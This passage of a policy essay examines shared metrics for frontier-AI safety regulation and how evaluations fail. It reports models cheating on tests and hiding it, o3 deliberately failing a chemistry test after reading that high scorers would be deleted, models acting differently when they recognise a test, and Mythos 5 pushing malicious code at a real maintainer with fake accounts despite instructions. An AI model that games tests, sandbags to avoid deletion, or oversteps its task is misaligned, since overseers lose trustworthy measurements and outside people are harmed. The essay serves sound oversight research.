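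This would bring in expertise without letting companies grade themselves, but "acceptable" would need a definition, because two licensed bodies could otherwise examine similar models and disagree. A developer that chooses and pays its verifier could also look for a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Independent experts are also scarce. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that receives developers' reports.

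| Proposal or rule | Who defines what is too dangerous | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Each developer, within general criteria | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for many models |
| SB 53 | Each developer, although the law defines a catastrophe | California's authorities |
| Frontier Act | Licensed private bodies judge what is acceptable | The same bodies |
| ARI's blueprint | The federal government | Government examiners, later with accredited verifiers |
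| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies |
| Microsoft's proposal | Governments, building on industry practice | Companies, outside testers and, for the most advanced models, governments |

In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed six principles to guide laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the federal government's proposed role in testing.

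The reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was about whether the federal government or the states should act. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute" that replaces state laws. It says experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. ARI's coalition instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

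Cato's argument partly applies to measurement. If fifty states each required a different biology test, developers would spend more on testing and outsiders would still have no common result. But states could all require the same test and still set different rules, with California acting at a lower score than Texas, for example. Even a single statute would not produce a common measure if it let each developer choose its own thresholds.

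The order in which the rules change may matter more than who writes them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposed federal framework in June and found that it relied on metrics for loss of control and self-improvement that do not exist. CAISI would develop them later, together with the companies it would measure. If Congress cancelled state laws first, the old rules would be gone before the new ones could work. A statute could avoid that gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests and thresholds were published and at least two independent teams had applied them to the same model and reached the same level.

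## What could a shared metric make worse?

Two independent teams could run the same test on a model, agree on its risk level and both be wrong. Today a bad test misleads only the people who rely on it. If everyone relied on the same bad test, developers would build their models with it in mind, and regulators, insurers and buyers would all act on the same mistake.

### Optimising for the score

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to steer the economy. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A test score is informative as long as it rises mainly because the ability it measures has improved. Once a release or a contract depends on the score, developers have a reason to find easier ways to change it.

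A developer can report an inflated score without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which would block 90% of all jailbreaks, and tries them on the same 100 public examples. If the results vary independently, the best version will typically block about 95 of the 100. The developer releases that version and reports a block rate of 95%, but it will block only 90% of new jailbreaks.

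A common threshold would also strengthen developers' incentive to get low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. If safeguards became compulsory at a score of 50, a developer whose model scored 51 would have good reason to look for flaws in the test, while one whose model scored 49 would not.

A model can also get a high score without having the ability being measured. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers could find different cheating rates for the same model.

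UK AISI has found cheating in every model it has checked. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models in cyber tests, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not clearly cheat more. If every attempt had gone unnoticed and had succeeded on a task the model could not otherwise solve, cheating would have raised GPT-5.4's score by about six percentage points more than Mythos Preview's, enough to reverse a close ranking.

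The usual remedy for models being trained on test questions is to keep some questions private. Canada's AI safety institute recommends this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies. Testers can compare a model's scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty. If it gets 80 of 100 public questions right but only 60 of 100 private ones, the gap exceeds the margin of error of about 12 points and suggests that the public questions were in its training data. The institute warns that testers must withhold a large proportion of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

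Private test questions eventually leak. Testers who reach a model through its developer's service send the questions to the developer's computers, and GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests while it was being tested. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage, but a harder new set would make every model look weaker unless testers carried over some of the old secret questions. Neither secrecy nor replacement helps if the test measures the wrong thing, since new questions of the same kind will have the same fault.

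### Models that recognise a test

According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and can change their behaviour accordingly. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts for the International AI Safety Report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

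This makes comparisons unfair when some models are more aware than others. Suppose that two models each misbehave in 20% of runs when they think a task is real and in 2% when they recognise a test. One recognises the test in 10% of runs and the other in 80%. Their measured rates of misbehaviour are:

0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 2% = 18.2%

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 2% = 5.6%

The second model looks more than three times as safe, although both would behave identically in real use.

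The UK institute encountered this problem when it investigated the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cyber test. The model had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers built 100 simulated cyber challenges and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

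| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave in other runs for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
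| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not be confident that better alignment explained the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

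GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that thinks the people in a test aren't real may attack more readily than it would if it thought they were, so the test could overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of some of their other comparisons because of this.

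Even ordinary safety tests can be biased in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one significantly shifted its performance, in opposite directions.

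A blogger's small experiment shows how much telling models that they are being tested could distort a ranking. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

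Testers may struggle to measure a model's awareness of being tested reliably enough to subtract its effect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But the ranking could change depending on which models had produced the real-use records, and questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another.

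Even a reliable score for test awareness would not give a simple way to correct test results. In eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that this awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits, so a model that is good at spotting tests does not necessarily behave differently in them. Counting how often models mention a test is no better. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean that it recognised fewer tests or that it recognised them without mentioning it.

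A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort capability scores too. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. The scenario was artificial, but it shows that a low score does not always mean a model lacks the ability.

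More realistic tests are the most promising response. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them, so the model has fewer clues that it is in a test. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers generally cannot get such conversations because they are private. Independent bodies most need a metric, but they would have the most difficulty applying one based on these conversations.

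Until outsiders can run such tests, they can at least weigh good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised the test, and readers could make that adjustment if a metric reported test awareness next to each score.

### What should testers publish?

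Other laboratories can repeat a test only if they know how it works, but a full account of a biology or cyber test could help an attacker and spoil the test.

The Canadian institute proposes selective disclosure. Testers would publish as much as they safely can about the test and its uncertainty, and disclose any conflict of interest. They would withhold dangerous content, jailbreak methods and some of the questions. In place of the dangerous content, they would explain how they created and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

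How much they share depends on the audience. For an invented test with 300 virology questions, the institute's advice would work roughly as follows.

| Audience | What it receives | What testers withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, method, settings, score, margin of error, harmless examples | The dangerous questions and any jailbreaks |
| Governments and other trusted testers | The questions and full records, under security controls | Nothing that they need to repeat the test |
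| The model's developer | Weaknesses in enough detail to fix them | Questions reserved for future tests |

This arrangement lets a second trusted laboratory run the whole test and publish its own score without making the questions public, so readers can compare results and do not have to rely on one tester. But someone must decide who counts as trusted, and a university outside the participating countries might be unable to check a result that affects it.

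Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. For example, Anthropic cited competition when it removed most of METR's best evidence about automated research, but competition is not among the institute's reasons for withholding details. Testers could limit abuse by stating what kind of information they withheld, why, and which independent body has seen it.

Even a score published without further detail can help attackers, because a ranking of safeguards, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, shows which model is easiest to misuse. But attackers could easily find this out themselves. Buyers and regulators are less likely to run 1,000 jailbreaks, so they probably gain more from publication than attackers do.

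### Passing a test for known dangers

If a regulator certifies that a model has passed the standard tests, buyers may assume the model is safe. The July incident shows why they could be wrong. UK AISI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, and a score on it would not have revealed the attacks. The institute discovered them because its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the incident points to "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions as well as when people misuse them.

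A shared metric can also obscure why a model passed. In the table of simulated attacks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero. Opus 5.5 mostly refrained because an attack would have been harmful or outside its instructions, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles. Two later, more capable OpenAI models attacked in 7% and then 32% of runs. Anyone relying on a certificate based on GPT-5.5's zero would have had no warning of this increase.

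Tests that consist only of questions may be even more misleading. In another simulation, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run that the researchers sampled. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

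An improving score can also give false assurance. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says testers cannot tell before release whether this has happened without deep access to a company's internal systems.

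One partial remedy is to treat a metric as a floor. A capability score would then show that a model can do at least this much, and might do more with a larger computing budget or better tools. Likewise, a developer would have to pass FAR.AI's minimal standard, but passing would not excuse it from further testing. Testers must check for cheating before they treat a capability score as a floor. They cannot treat a measured rate of misbehaviour as one, because it may be too low if the model detected the test, or too high if the model treated the situation as harmless.

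*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five benchmarks, which were reasonably valid for concrete types of harm but much less so for harms that depend on context or social norms. A certificate should therefore list the dangers the tests covered and those they did not.

Certificates and scales should also expire. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling every few months. If a doubling takes four months, task length grows eightfold between yearly reviews. The same page reports that recent downloadable models perform about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw, may therefore reach a level before the next yearly review that only closed models can reach today.

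Reviews every three or six months would suit cybersecurity better, with an extra review whenever leading models approach the top score or an incident falls outside the existing categories. But each review would give companies a chance to lobby for easier tests. Regulators could limit this by letting officials add a test at any time but requiring them to publish their reasons before removing one.

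Some testing should stay outside the metric. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming or limit innovation, and overly rigid tests can do the same. If a government spent, say, a fifth of its testing budget on open-ended investigations, its staff could look for behaviour that no category covers yet and propose new categories at the next review.
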